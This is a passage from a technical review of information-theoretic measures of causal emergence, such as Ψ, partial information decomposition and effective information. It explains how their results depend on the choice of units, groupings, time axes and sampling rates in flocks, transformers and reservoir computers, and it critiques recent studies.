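The dispute over redundancy also affects ΦID. A common defence of MMI is that, for variables with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) joint distribution, it gives the same answer as BROJA and several other rules. Liardi and colleagues specify that this holds for two sources and a single-variable target. In ΦID, however, the target is often the joint future of two units, which raises the two-bit copy problem again. Under MMI, even two units that never interact can show positive Syn→Syn.

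### Testing a chosen macro-variable with Ψ

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system can have a causally emergent macro-variable exactly when its present units carry synergistic information about their joint future. Measuring that synergy in full is impractical for a large system. If a researcher already has a candidate macro-variable *V*, she can compute a much simpler quantity:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_j I(X^j_t;V_{t+1})$$

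This is the information *V* carries about its own future, minus the sum of the information each unit carries about *V*'s future. Calculating it requires only pairwise mutual informations, one for each unit and one for *V*, and no redundancy rule.

If *V* is the parity of the two units, its present value determines its next value, which gives 1 bit. Each unit alone contributes 0, so Ψ is 1 bit. If the parity persists only 90% of the time, Ψ falls to 0.53 bits. Ψ takes the same values for a hundred units whose overall parity persists at these rates.

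A positive Ψ is sufficient evidence of emergence in this sense. It means that *V* predicts more than the sum of the units' separate predictions, which could not happen if everything *V* predicted were available from one unit or another. The units must therefore carry some of the information jointly. This holds under any redundancy rule with a few basic properties.

A negative Ψ is inconclusive because the sum counts shared information more than once. Suppose each of three units stores two bits. One bit is the same in all three units and never changes. Each unit's other bit varies at random, except that the parity of these bits stays the same. If *V* consists of the shared bit and the parity, it predicts 2 bits of its own future. Each unit contains the shared bit and so predicts 1 bit, which makes the sum 3. Ψ is then −1, even though the parity persists. With ten units it is −8. If the researcher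 had chosen the parity alone as *V*, Ψ would have been 1 bit in either system.

Rosas and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre of mass as *V*. Ψ was positive when the birds moderately avoided each other. Without avoidance, they circled the centre so regularly that each bird's motion predicted the centre's future well. Summed over the birds, this predictive information exceeded what the centre carried about its own future, making Ψ negative.

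Two other quantities, Γ and Δ, help identify the kind of emergence. Γ is the most information that *V* carries about the next state of any single unit. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, *V* is causally decoupled. Δ is the information *V* carries about one unit's next state minus the sum of what each unit individually carries about it, and a positive value is sufficient for downward causation. Rosas and colleagues tested Ψ and Γ on the Game of Life, a grid of on-off cells with fixed update rules in which stable patterns move and collide. They used the types of pattern present among 225 cells as *V*. Ψ was 0.58 and Γ was only 0.009, so the pattern types predicted later pattern types but almost nothing about any one cell.

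### Adding the redundancy back

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct Ψ by restoring what the sum subtracts too often. Information that all *n* units share enters the sum *n* times and should enter once, so the first correction adds it back *n* − 1 times:

$$\Psi^{(1,1)} = \Psi + (n-1)\, I_\cap$$

where *I*<sub>∩</sub> is the redundancy among all the units about the future of *V*. In the three-unit example this gives −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 bit, and with ten units −8 + 9 × 1 = 1 bit. Both recover the persistent parity.

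The first correction misses information that only some units share. If just two of the three units hold the shared bit, Ψ is 2 − 2 = 0, and the redundancy among all three is also 0, so the correction changes nothing. A second correction adds the redundancy in each group of *n* − 1 units and adjusts for what those groups have in common, which brings the result to 1 bit. Further corrections of this kind eventually give the full synergy. The second correction needs roughly *n* more redundancy values and the third roughly *n*²/2, so in a large network a researcher has to stop early.

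Sas and colleagues report that the corrected measures detect emergence in both simulated and real flocking data. But unlike plain Ψ, the correction needs a redundancy rule, and they use MMI. If two independent units each keep their value forever and *V* is the pair of values, Ψ is 2 − 2 = 0. MMI adds back 1 bit of redundancy, so the corrected value is 1 bit, whereas under BROJA it stays at 0. A positive corrected value is therefore weaker evidence than a positive Ψ, and under MMI the first correction is as large as any non-negative decomposition allows.

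### More than two sources

The number of PID terms grows extremely fast, because every combination of groups of sources can share information:

| Sources | Terms to find | Equations from mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

ΦID squares the number of terms, so five units have more than 57 million. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit for a full PID at five sources. For larger systems, they list several alternatives, including computing only the terms of interest, using a reduced decomposition whose size grows in proportion to the number of sources, and decomposing every pair or triplet and averaging the results. Averaging over pairs is feasible for hundreds of units, but it misses synergy that requires more than two. For example, if the target is the parity of three fair bits, every pair carries 0 bits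 about it, so the average synergy over pairs is zero.

O-information is another alternative. It needs neither a target nor a redundancy rule:

$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_j \left[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\right]$$

Here *X*<sub>−*j*</sub> stands for all the variables except *X*<sub>*j*</sub>. O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. It is +1 bit for three copies of one fair bit and −1 bit for the two inputs and output of an XOR gate. For three variables, Ω equals Red − Syn, whichever variable is the target, so Ω is −0.189 bits for the AND gate.

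O-information measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so it can be zero when both are present. Suppose two sources share one bit and each also has a private bit, and the target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the private bits. There is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, but Ω is 0. Hi-Fi also works from the balance, and it gives zero for both redundancy and synergy. MMI and BROJA both correctly give 1 bit of each.

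### Synergy under intervention

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, compute synergy from EI instead of from observed activity. They define

$$\text{Syn} = EI(\text{all sources} \to \text{target}) - \sum_i EI(\text{source } i \to \text{target})$$

The maximum-entropy intervention makes the sources independent of each other, and Yang and colleagues prove that the synergy of a discrete system is never negative under this condition. It is 1 bit for XOR, 0.189 bits for AND and 0 for the two-bit copy. Calculating it for *n* sources requires only *n* + 1 values of EI instead of thousands of terms.

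The total synergy also equals the synergy between groups of sources plus the synergy within each group. Suppose a target consists of two bits, the XOR of A and B and a copy of C. With three separate sources, the synergy is 2 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit. If the researcher treats A and B as one source, the synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the missing bit is the synergy between A and B.

Yang and colleagues justify the subtraction by arguing that independent sources have no redundancy. This holds under some rules but not under MMI or BROJA, which both give 0.311 bits of redundancy for an AND gate with independent inputs. Their method therefore also depends on a choice of rule, and for two sources it gives the smallest synergy that any non-negative decomposition allows. It is a conservative measure of synergy in the mechanism, but it may overstate synergy in the network's ordinary activity. For the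 XOR gate with the lopsided input A, where B alone carried 0.53 bits about the output, every non-negative decomposition of the observed data gives the remaining 0.47 bits as synergy, while the intervention gives 1 bit.

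## Choosing the units and how to group them

The XOR examples so far took it for granted that the gate's two inputs are its parts. The same four states can be described differently. Let *a* and *b* be independent fair bits, and let the target be *a* XOR *b*. The synergy is 1 bit, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats this as the canonical case. Now describe the states with *u* = *a* XOR *b* and *v* = *b*:

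| *a* | *b* | *u* | *v* | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The relabelling loses no information, because *a* equals *u* XOR *v*. The new units *u* and *v* are also independent fair bits, but *u* alone now carries the whole bit and *v* carries none, so the synergy is 0. The same relabelling removes the causal emergence from the pair of units with persistent parity. Ψ for the parity is 1 bit with the original units. With *u* and *v* as the units, the parity is itself a unit, and Ψ is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

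EI is less sensitive to the choice of units. Relabelling the states only reorders the rows and columns of the transition matrix, so the EI of the fine description stays the same. The units still affect which coarse descriptions a researcher will find. For example, she can get the parity by ignoring *v*, but not by ignoring *a* or *b*. When activations are continuous, the choice of units can also change EI, because setting two units at random within fixed ranges covers a square of states, and doing the same along axes rotated by 45 degrees covers a differently oriented square.

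*Greater than the parts* includes a version of the XOR relabelling and defends the result, arguing that the theory is about how a whole relates to its parts, so its figures should change if the parts do. This argument works well for a flock, where the birds are clearly the parts, but less well for a neural network, which can be divided in several reasonable ways.

### Parts of a transformer

The residual stream is the hardest case. Components connect to it only through their own weights, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust those weights to compensate, and get exactly the same text from the model. (Normalisation steps complicate this slightly in some models.) Training may make some coordinates unusually active, but the design gives no reason to treat individual coordinates as parts.

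Rotating the axes alone can change the synergy. Suppose two coordinates vary independently, each with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1, and a later unit receives their sum plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each coordinate carries ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.292 bits about that unit, and together they carry ½ log₂ 3 = 0.792 bits. The synergy is 0.5 bits under MMI, and it exceeds the redundancy by 0.208 bits under any rule. If the researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis points along the sum and carries all 0.792 bits while the other carries none, so the synergy falls to 0.

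Neurons have a better claim to be parts. The network applies its simple function to each neuron separately, so rotating a layer of neurons would change what it computes. Other units have claims of their own:

| Unit | Why it is a plausible part | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The network applies a function to each one separately | There are too many to compare every pair |
| Attention head | It has its own attention pattern and can be removed alone | Its output is a vector, which someone has to summarise |
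| Expert | The router switches it on or off as a block | It is inactive for most tokens |
| Layer | It adds its update at a fixed point in the sequence | Any synergy inside it is hidden |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | It often matches a recognisable property of the text | It depends on a second trained network |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers treat each direction as a feature. If one feature captures a property that several neurons carry only jointly, synergy among the neurons becomes unique information in the feature, as it did with *u*. Synergy among features can therefore be low even when synergy among neurons is high. The features can also change with the size of the dictionary, and they never rebuild the activations perfectly.

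The choice also determines how much computation is needed. A model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,000 feed-forward neurons, has 496 pairs of layers, 523,776 pairs of heads and about 100 billion pairs of neurons.

Larger units hide the interactions inside them. *Greater than the parts* defines emergence of order *k* as predictive information that the system carries but no group of *k* or fewer parts has. If ten units have a persistent overall parity and are otherwise random, the emergence is of order 9, since even nine units together predict nothing. Treating the same units as five pairs lowers the highest possible order to 4, and treating all ten as one unit leaves no emergence to measure. Someone who uses whole layers as units could therefore miss strong synergy between heads in the same layer.

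### Reducing a vector to its length

In their study of language models, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at each token and discarded its direction, according to Riedl and Rosas.

Suppose a head's output always has length 1 and points in one of four directions with equal probability. The direction carries 2 bits that later layers can use, and the length carries 0 bits because it never changes. If we measured only the length, the head would appear to carry no information, however important it was.

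Replacing each head's vector with its length can also create synergy. Let *a* and *c* be independent fair bits, and let the target be *a*. Head 1's direction encodes *a*, and its length encodes *a* XOR *c*. Head 2's length encodes *c*. With full vectors, head 1 alone determines *a*, so the synergy is 0. With lengths only, neither head alone carries any information about *a*, but the two together determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. Using lengths can therefore raise or lower the measured synergy, so a researcher can't assume that the result is an underestimate.

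Another problem is that the length includes parts of the output that no later layer uses. One alternative is to keep only the directions to which later layers respond most strongly. Another is to sort the vectors into a few clusters and record which cluster each vector belongs to. Both keep some information about direction but need more data for a reliable estimate.

Riedl and Rosas recommend repeating an analysis with other choices. In the research they review, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues come closest to testing the choice of units, having found a similar pattern in attention heads and in experts. This is encouraging, but heads and experts are different components, so it does not show that the result would hold if someone divided the same activity differently, for example by using full head vectors instead of their lengths.

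### Fifteen ways to group four states

Even with the units settled, a coarse description requires a grouping. The four-state system in which states 1 to 3 move at random among themselves and state 4 stays put is small enough to check completely. It has fifteen possible groupings, including the fine description, and because states 1 to 3 are interchangeable, these fall into seven kinds:

| Grouping | Number of this kind | EI (bits) | Closed? |
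|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 3 | 0.918 | Yes |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} (fine description) | 1 | 0.811 | Yes |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 3 | 0.082 | No |
| {1}, {2}, {3,4} | 3 | 0.073 | No |
| {1,2,4}, {3} | 3 | 0.011 | No |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1 | 0 | Yes |

One possible grouping is {1,2}, {3,4}. From {1,2}, the system returns to {1,2} with probability 2/3. Setting it to {3,4} means picking state 3 or state 4 at random, and it then stays in {3,4} with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. Because the system stays in the same coarse state only two times in three, the EI is 0.082 bits.

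Of the fourteen coarser groupings, only four have a higher EI than the fine description. Hoel expects this in general, since most coarse descriptions of a system are poor, such as one that merges a computer's logic gates at random. One grouping with a higher EI is enough to show causal emergence, and Liu and Zhang say that anyone claiming emergence must present it. Because most groupings are poor, a researcher who reports no emergence has to rule out every allowed grouping, or say which ones she tried.

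Results can vary widely with group size, even when the method of grouping stays the same. *A Law of Emergence* (Chen, 2025) simulated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbours, and averaged the magnets over square blocks. EI per block was 0.03 bits for single magnets, rose to 1.46 for blocks 16 magnets wide and fell to 1.08 for blocks 32 wide. The paper is a single-author preprint and does not study neural networks. Part of the rise may also occur because a single magnet has only two states, while the average of 256 magnets can take 257 values.

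### Searching for a grouping

Ten units can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, which a computer can still check one by one if each calculation is fast. Twenty units can be partitioned in about 52 trillion ways. There are far more ways to group states than units. Ten on-off units have 1,024 joint states, and the number of ways to sort those into just two groups has 308 digits. Researchers therefore need a shortcut for all but very small systems.

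Greedy merging starts from the finest description, tries every pair, keeps the merger that raises the score most, and repeats. For ten units it needs at most 165 trials, but it can stop too early. For example, the four joint states of the pair of units with persistent parity have an EI of 1 bit. Merging either the two states in which the units match or the two in which they differ lowers EI to 0.918 bits, and any other first merger lowers it to 0.333 bits. A search that accepts only improvements in EI therefore stops immediately, before reaching the two-state parity description. If the score is EI divided by its maximum, it rises from 0.5 to 0.579 after one of the two better mergers and to 1 after the other, so the search reaches the parity description.

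Liu and Zhang describe a version of spectral clustering that projects the rows of the transition matrix onto its leading singular vectors, clusters the projected rows and merges the states in each cluster. In the four-state system, the singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so two singular vectors capture the whole matrix. Rows 1 to 3 are identical and project to the same point, while row 4 projects to a different one, so the method finds {1,2,3} and {4} without trying the other groupings. Spectral clustering can also group units that have high mutual information with each other. This finds redundant groups but misses XOR-like ones, where every pair of units has zero mutual information.

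For continuous activations, a neural network can learn the grouping. Yuan and colleagues describe the Neural Information Squeezer, which uses an invertible network to convert the fine state into a new list of numbers. It keeps the first *q* of them as the macro-variable and treats the rest as noise, while another network learns to predict the macro-variable's next value. Running the invertible network backwards converts a macro-state back into a fine state, so no separate decoder is needed. The researcher compares the EI per dimension for different values of *q*. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained such a system to maximise EI directly, and reduced brain scans of people watching film clips to a single number. Riedl and Rosas note that Ψ can also be a training objective.

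Learned maps are the most flexible option, but they are also the easiest to misinterpret because they can choose new units while grouping them. For example, a map that can compute XOR can turn *a* and *b* into *u* and *v*.

### Testing the best grouping on new data

The best score in a large search is partly due to luck. Two unrelated on-off variables recorded 1,000 times appear to share about 0.0007 bits of information on average. Among 115,975 independent pairs of such variables, the highest-scoring pair typically appears to share about 0.014 bits, or twenty times as much. Real groupings overlap, so the effect is smaller, but it always inflates the best score.

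This can matter even in a search over six block sizes, as in Chen's second system, a simulation of ants that communicate by leaving trails. EI was highest for blocks 8 wide, at 0.860 bits, and the next highest value was 0.760 bits. Each value has a standard error of 0.05, so the difference between them is about 1.4 times its own standard error. Chen treats a statistical comparison of curves as confirming the peak, but the two values alone are not enough to determine which block size is best.

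The remedy is to search on one part of the data and measure on another:

1. Divide the recordings by document or prompt. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so dividing by token would leave the two parts too similar.
2. Run the search on one part, then freeze the grouping, the number of groups and the way each unit is summarised.
3. Calculate the final figure on the other part.
4. Run the same search on an untrained network or shuffled data, and compare the held-out figures.

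The last step is useful even when the researcher knows the transition matrix exactly, because a random matrix also has a best grouping, and that grouping may have a higher EI than the fine description.

Held-out data can't show that the researcher searched the right set of groupings. Liu and Zhang advise fixing the fine description, the allowed coarse descriptions and any further constraints before optimising. They also warn that several groupings may tie for the best score, and that the best coarse description may still score lower than the fine one.

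### Fixing the choice in advance

Dynamical independence doesn't depend on how the fine units are labelled. A macro-variable is dynamically independent if knowing the system's detailed past, in addition to the variable's own past, doesn't improve the prediction of its next value. Any improvement, measured in bits, is the variable's dynamical dependence. The persistent parity has a dependence of zero whether the researcher uses the original units or *u* and *v*. In the four-state system, with each state equally likely at the start and one step of history, the dependence is zero for the grouping {1,2,3}, {4} and 0.230 bits for {1,2}, {3,4}.

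In a linear system, a researcher who wants three linear macro-variables, for example, can search for the three-dimensional subspace with the smallest dynamical dependence. This suits the residual stream because a subspace doesn't depend on the axes used to describe it. But a network's layers are nonlinear, so the calculation would be an approximation. Mutual information between noiseless continuous variables may also be infinite, so the researcher would have to add noise or bin the values. Dynamical independence also doesn't guarantee that a variable is interesting, since a series of independent coin tosses meets the criterion.

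Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, develop this idea by comparing emergent levels with software, which follows its own rules whatever the electrons in the hardware are doing. They define three kinds of closure:

- Informational closure: the macro-variable's past predicts its entire future as well as the complete fine past does.
- Causal closure: every distinction in the fine past that matters for the macro-variable's future is visible in the macro-variable's own past.
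- Computational closure: the simplest predictive model of the macro-variable is a coarse-graining of the simplest predictive model of the whole system.

Their "simplest predictive model" is an ε-machine, which merges all histories that lead to the same predictions into one causal state. They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For macro-variables computed from the system's present state, both imply computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold. Despite its name, causal closure supports claims about interventions only if the researcher observes the whole system. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, says it is unclear how these closures relate to the older idea that something emergent must be new.

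Requiring closure rules out many groupings before any search for high EI. In the four-state system, it leaves six of the fifteen possible groupings. Five of these have the same two causal states, which distinguish the group of three states from state 4. The sixth merges all four states and has only one causal state. The ε-machine therefore gives the grouping with the highest EI without calculating EI.

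Rosas and colleagues use the same step to remove false discoveries. A noise variable is informationally closed, but its ε-machine has only one state, so it performs no computation. If a system contains two copies of one process, each copy is closed, but their ε-machines are equivalent and count as the same computation. Without this step, redundant heads could appear as separate macro-variables.

Exact closure is probably too strict for trained networks, so a researcher would have to set a tolerance beforehand. Liu and Zhang define a closure defect as the largest difference between the result of running the fine system and then merging states, and the result of merging states and then running the coarse model. In the version of the four-state system where state 3 leaks, the averaged coarse model is least accurate for state 3. It gives a 1/12 chance of moving to state 4, while the true chance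 is 1/4, so the defect, measured as a difference in probability, is 1/6. A coarse model with a chance of 1/8 would reduce the defect to 1/8, the lowest possible for that grouping. With a tolerance of 0.1, the researcher would reject the grouping even though it raises EI.

A more practical approach is to choose the units someone intends to intervene on. Rosas and colleagues observe that it is easy to raise the temperature of a glass of water but almost impossible to control the momentum of one molecule, so temperature is the more useful variable. This argument rules out fewer variables in a neural network, where an engineer can set almost any of them, so the purpose of the measurement has to narrow the choice. An engineer who wants to remove heads to make a model cheaper to run should treat heads as the units and use their full outputs if possible. If she plans to steer the model by adding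 a vector to the residual stream, the unit should be that vector's direction, and she may learn little from the synergy between heads about what the intervention will do.

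## Choosing what counts as time

Ψ and ΦID relate a system's present state to its future state. The future state is easy to identify for a flock of birds, which changes over time. An image classifier that turns one picture into one label has no obvious future state, because its activity passes through each layer once and stops. Before applying either measure to a network, a researcher has to choose a sequence of states to treat as time.

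### What the measures require

PID alone needs no time axis, because its target can be the network's answer. But Ψ uses the same macro-variable at both time steps. ΦID's terms describe how information moves between unit 1 and unit 2, so each unit must still be the same unit a step later.

In a plain feedforward network, neuron 1 of one layer and neuron 1 of the next have only their number in common. Suppose neuron 1 of the later layer copies a random bit from neuron 1 of the earlier layer, while neuron 2 of the later layer is independent of both earlier neurons. ΦID gives 1 bit of Un₁→Un₁, or storage. Swapping the two later neurons, along with their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged, but ΦID now gives that bit as Un₁→Un₂, or transfer.

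Rosas and colleagues developed their theory for systems that are fully observed and Markovian, meaning that the present state contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. They acknowledge that experimental data often violate both conditions.

Many analyses also assume that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same at every moment. A researcher with many separate runs can avoid this assumption by always comparing the same two moments. In their Game of Life test, Rosas and colleagues simulated many collisions between two patterns, each time taking the board before the collision as the present and the board 1,000 updates later as the future. But if she pools all the moments of a recording, any drift will look like information. Suppose two unconnected units are 0 for the first 50 tokens of every response and 1 for the last 50. If she pools the 99 pairs of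 consecutive tokens, each unit carries 0.93 bits about the next value of either unit. At any single position, neither unit varies from one response to another, so the information is 0.

### Four candidates

| Candidate | Do the same variables recur? | What carries information forward? | Stationary? | A lag of one means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent steps | Yes | The units' own activity, plus any new input | Roughly, after a warm-up on steady input | One update of the network |
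| Generated tokens | Yes | Cached keys and values, and the sampled token | No | One token |
| Layer depth | Only in the residual stream | The stream itself | No, because each layer has its own weights | One layer |
| Training steps | Yes | The updated weights | No | One weight update, or one interval between saved versions |

Recurrent steps fit the theory best, since the same units update with the same weights each time. The main complication is outside input: if all the units follow the same smooth input, their current states will predict one another's future states even if the units barely interact.

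A language model also uses the same heads and neurons for every token it generates, but their activity does not simply carry over from one token to the next. At each position, an attention head computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the software stores in a cache. At later positions, the head uses the stored keys to set how much of each value to bring in. Apart from the cache, only the sampled token carries information forward.

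Layer 10 computes its keys and values before its heads produce their outputs, so those outputs can reach the next token's pass through the cache only in layers 11 and above. A head's current output can therefore affect its own next output only through the sampled token, which carries at most 17 bits in a model with a vocabulary of 128,000. If the current outputs of two heads in the same layer predict their next outputs well, most of that predictive power probably comes from earlier text that influences both. The complete state includes the whole cache, which grows with every token, so a recording of the heads alone is neither complete nor Markovian.

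Activations aren't stationary over token time either. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of language model activations, roughly the number of variables needed to describe how they vary, rises steadily along a text. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. These findings are a concern for *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which treats generated tokens as time and records heads over responses of 100 tokens.

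Layer depth could serve as the time axis for the residual stream, because the stream has the same coordinates at every layer. One problem is that attention brings in information from other positions, so the stream at one position isn't a closed system. A more serious problem is that the stream carries numbers forward even when a layer does nothing with them. Suppose two coordinates each hold an independent random bit and a layer leaves both unchanged. Neither coordinate alone predicts the parity of the pair after the layer, but the parity before the layer does, so Ψ is 1 bit. Under the theory this is emergence, even though the layer has computed nothing.

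Training steps are the weakest candidate for the time in Ψ, because a researcher would have to compare the network's weights before and after an update, and would need many training runs to estimate the probabilities. Researchers usually take the simpler approach of saving versions of the network (checkpoints) during training, measuring each one on another time axis, and plotting the results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did this with Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints. Their graph has training on the horizontal axis, but the "next step" in the measure is still the next token.

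### How far ahead to look

Riedl and Rosas include the lag in their formula for Ψ and call it the integration timescale. If a pair's parity has a 90% chance of persisting at each step, Ψ is 0.53 bits at a lag of one, 0.32 at two, 0.08 at five and 0.01 at ten. A lag can also be too short. If an unrecorded unit holds the parity for one step, the pair's parity can match its value two steps earlier but be unrelated to its value one step earlier. Ψ is then 0 at a lag of one and 1 bit at a lag of two. A transformer can do something similar because its attention heads can retrieve information from hundreds of tokens back.

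It is therefore better to report a range of lags. Rosas and colleagues did so for recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain. Their macro-variable was the animal's wrist position, as predicted from those recordings. Ψ was positive at lags from 8 milliseconds up to about 0.2 seconds. At longer lags, the macro-variable and the individual electrodes had almost the same predictive power.

The sampling rate also affects Ψ. Take 500 units and a macro-variable *V*, all with Gaussian distributions. Each unit has a correlation of 0.1 with *V* at the same moment and says nothing further about *V*'s future. The correlation of *V* with its own past decays exponentially, falling to 1/e (37%) over some fixed period. A researcher who takes more samples within that period gets a different result:

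| Samples per period | *V* about its own next value (bits) | Sum over the 500 units (bits) | Ψ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 2.97 | −1.7 |
| 100 | 2.83 | 3.55 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.48 | 3.62 | 0.9 |

With faster sampling, each value of *V* is closer to a copy of the previous one, so its information about its own future can grow without limit. The units' information about *V*'s future can't grow as much, because each unit is only weakly correlated with *V*. The sign of Ψ therefore changes even though the system is the same.

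### A reservoir with a trained bottleneck

A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal connections stay fixed at their starting values. Normally the researcher trains only a readout, which converts the reservoir's activity into an output. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, put a trainable narrow layer, called a bottleneck, between a reservoir of 500 units and its readout. The network had to predict the next step of a ten-variable series. They made each series by randomly rotating a three-variable system, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor, into ten dimensions and adding some noise.

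The network was trained on three such systems, then tested on new rotations of them and on three other systems not used in training. Without the bottleneck, it learned the training data but failed both tests. With the bottleneck, it passed both, and it did best when the bottleneck had ten units, the same number as the input.

For Ψ, the parts were the 500 reservoir units and the macro-variable was a three-number summary of the bottleneck's activity. During training, prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose. Rajpal and Goodman interpret the fall as memorisation and the rise as generalisation. They compare the turning point to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later suddenly begins to generalise. The comparison is loose, since in their later experiments with this design, error on new rotations and unfamiliar systems also fell steadily.

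They also report that networks with more emergent representations generalise better. They tested this by relating prediction error to the two halves of Ψ across trained models, allowing for differences between systems. Error was lower when the macro-variable predicted its own future well. It was also lower when the individual units predicted the macro-variable's future well, although a link with Ψ would suggest the opposite. Stronger prediction by the units went with higher error only with the macro-variable's self-prediction held constant. The result therefore supports a link between generalisation and a predictable, widely distributed representation only after this adjustment.

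Their finding that harder tasks lead to higher Ψ is more doubtful. They made tasks harder by sampling each series more sparsely, so that fewer samples fell within the time its correlation with its past took to drop to 1/e. This also lengthened the step over which they computed Ψ. In the calculation above, sparser sampling lowers Ψ, so it would not produce their result alone. But they also divided each curve by the absolute value of Ψ at the first epoch (one round of training), which depends on the sampling too.

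### The follow-up with scrambled targets

In *Invariance before structure* (2026), Rajpal and Goodman repeated the experiment with controls. They trained 20 replicate ensembles, combining five random reservoirs with four sets of data. Each ensemble covered 100 settings of the reservoir, such as the strength of its input, and four starting points for the bottleneck. The control runs kept the same input but replaced the target with either a time-shuffled version of the correct series or a series from another sequence.

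Ψ fell to its minimum by about epoch 10 and completed half of its later rise by about epoch 40. In both controls, Ψ also dipped but never recovered. The dip therefore can't be specific to learning the task, which weakens the earlier interpretation of the dip as memorisation. Ψ recovered only when the network could learn how the series actually unfolds in time.

Over training, Ψ rose about 115 nats (166 bits) more in the networks with the correct target than in their controls. Each control had ten replicates, and the reported *p*-value of 0.002 matches a sign test in which all ten pairs differ in the same direction. Better self-prediction alone could produce this gain only if a three-number macro-variable predicted each of its components to almost 17 significant digits. Most of the gain must therefore come from the terms that involve the 500 individual units, at an average of 0.23 nats per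 unit.

Ψ remained negative throughout, even after Rajpal and Goodman added a correction from Sas and colleagues that restores some of the redundancy subtracted too many times. They had expected a negative value with 500 units, because the correction doesn't cover information that many units share.

### What a rising but negative Ψ can show

Suppose ten units all store the same permanent bit, and *V* is that bit. *V* predicts 1 bit of its own future, and each unit predicts that same bit, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. If seven of the units become random, Ψ rises to 1 − 3 = −2 only because fewer units hold the bit. There is no synergy before or after the change. New synergy can also go undetected if redundancy grows faster.

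A rise within negative values therefore doesn't show that emergence has appeared or increased. In their first study, Rajpal and Goodman say that a more positive Ψ indicates a higher degree of emergence, which the example contradicts. In the follow-up, they more carefully interpret a rise as meaning that the representation's future has become more predictable from the representation itself and less attributable to any single unit. But these two changes need not occur together. In the ten-unit example, *V* predicts its own future equally well before and after the rise.

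A control with a scrambled target makes the trend more informative. The reservoir is fixed, so its units respond to a given input in the same way at every epoch with either target, and only the bottleneck changes. The comparison therefore shows that learning the real order of events leads the bottleneck to select a different summary of the same activity, one whose future depends less on what the units predict separately. Training doesn't alter the reservoir's own dynamics, so their capacity for emergence stays the same.

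Dividing by the magnitude of the starting value makes such a trend harder to interpret. A change from −1,000 to −500 and a change from −10 to −5 both become a rise from −1 to −0.5. A paper should give the raw values and plot the two parts of Ψ separately.

### Reservoirs evolved for prediction or for emergence

In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) found that smaller reservoirs can reach positive values. Their reservoirs had 100 units, with connections based on a map of the links between 100 regions of the human brain. After 500 steps of real data, each reservoir ran for 1,000 more steps with its own predictions as input. This arrangement suits the theory well because the reservoir receives no outside input and its present state determines its next one. They used the forecast as the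 macro-variable, and they set the lag to one because the network predicts one step ahead.

Tolle and colleagues evolved five settings of the reservoirs, such as the density of connections, over 3,000 generations. Selecting for accurate forecasts of the Lorenz system also raised Ψ, and selecting for high Ψ improved the forecasts, apart from occasional spikes in error. They then tried 4,000 random combinations of settings on six chaotic systems. If Ψ was positive, the forecast usually succeeded, with a median probability above 0.8. In four of the six systems, forecasts without a positive Ψ usually failed, but in others some reservoirs succeeded without it.

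In another test, Tolle and colleagues shuffled the trained readout's weights. In the reservoir they had evolved for high Ψ, trained readouts nearly always gave a positive Ψ and shuffled ones never did. They take this as a sign that the emergence carries information relevant to the task and isn't just a product of smooth forecasts. But the forecast feeds back into the reservoir, so shuffling the readout probably changed the units' activity as well as the macro-variable. Fewer units and short time steps (0.005 time units for the Lorenz system) would also each raise Ψ in the sampling calculation above.

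These results are the strongest in this group because a positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence, while a negative Ψ isn't, even if it is rising. But they don't show that emergence causes good prediction. Tolle and colleagues point out that they could not change emergence without changing other things, so some hidden property may improve both. They also found no consistent relationship between a system's complexity and how much successful prediction depended on emergence, which is another reason to doubt that harder tasks generally require more emergence. Randomly wired reservoirs did as well as the brain-like ones on both prediction and emergence.

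### Emergence and reward in reinforcement learning

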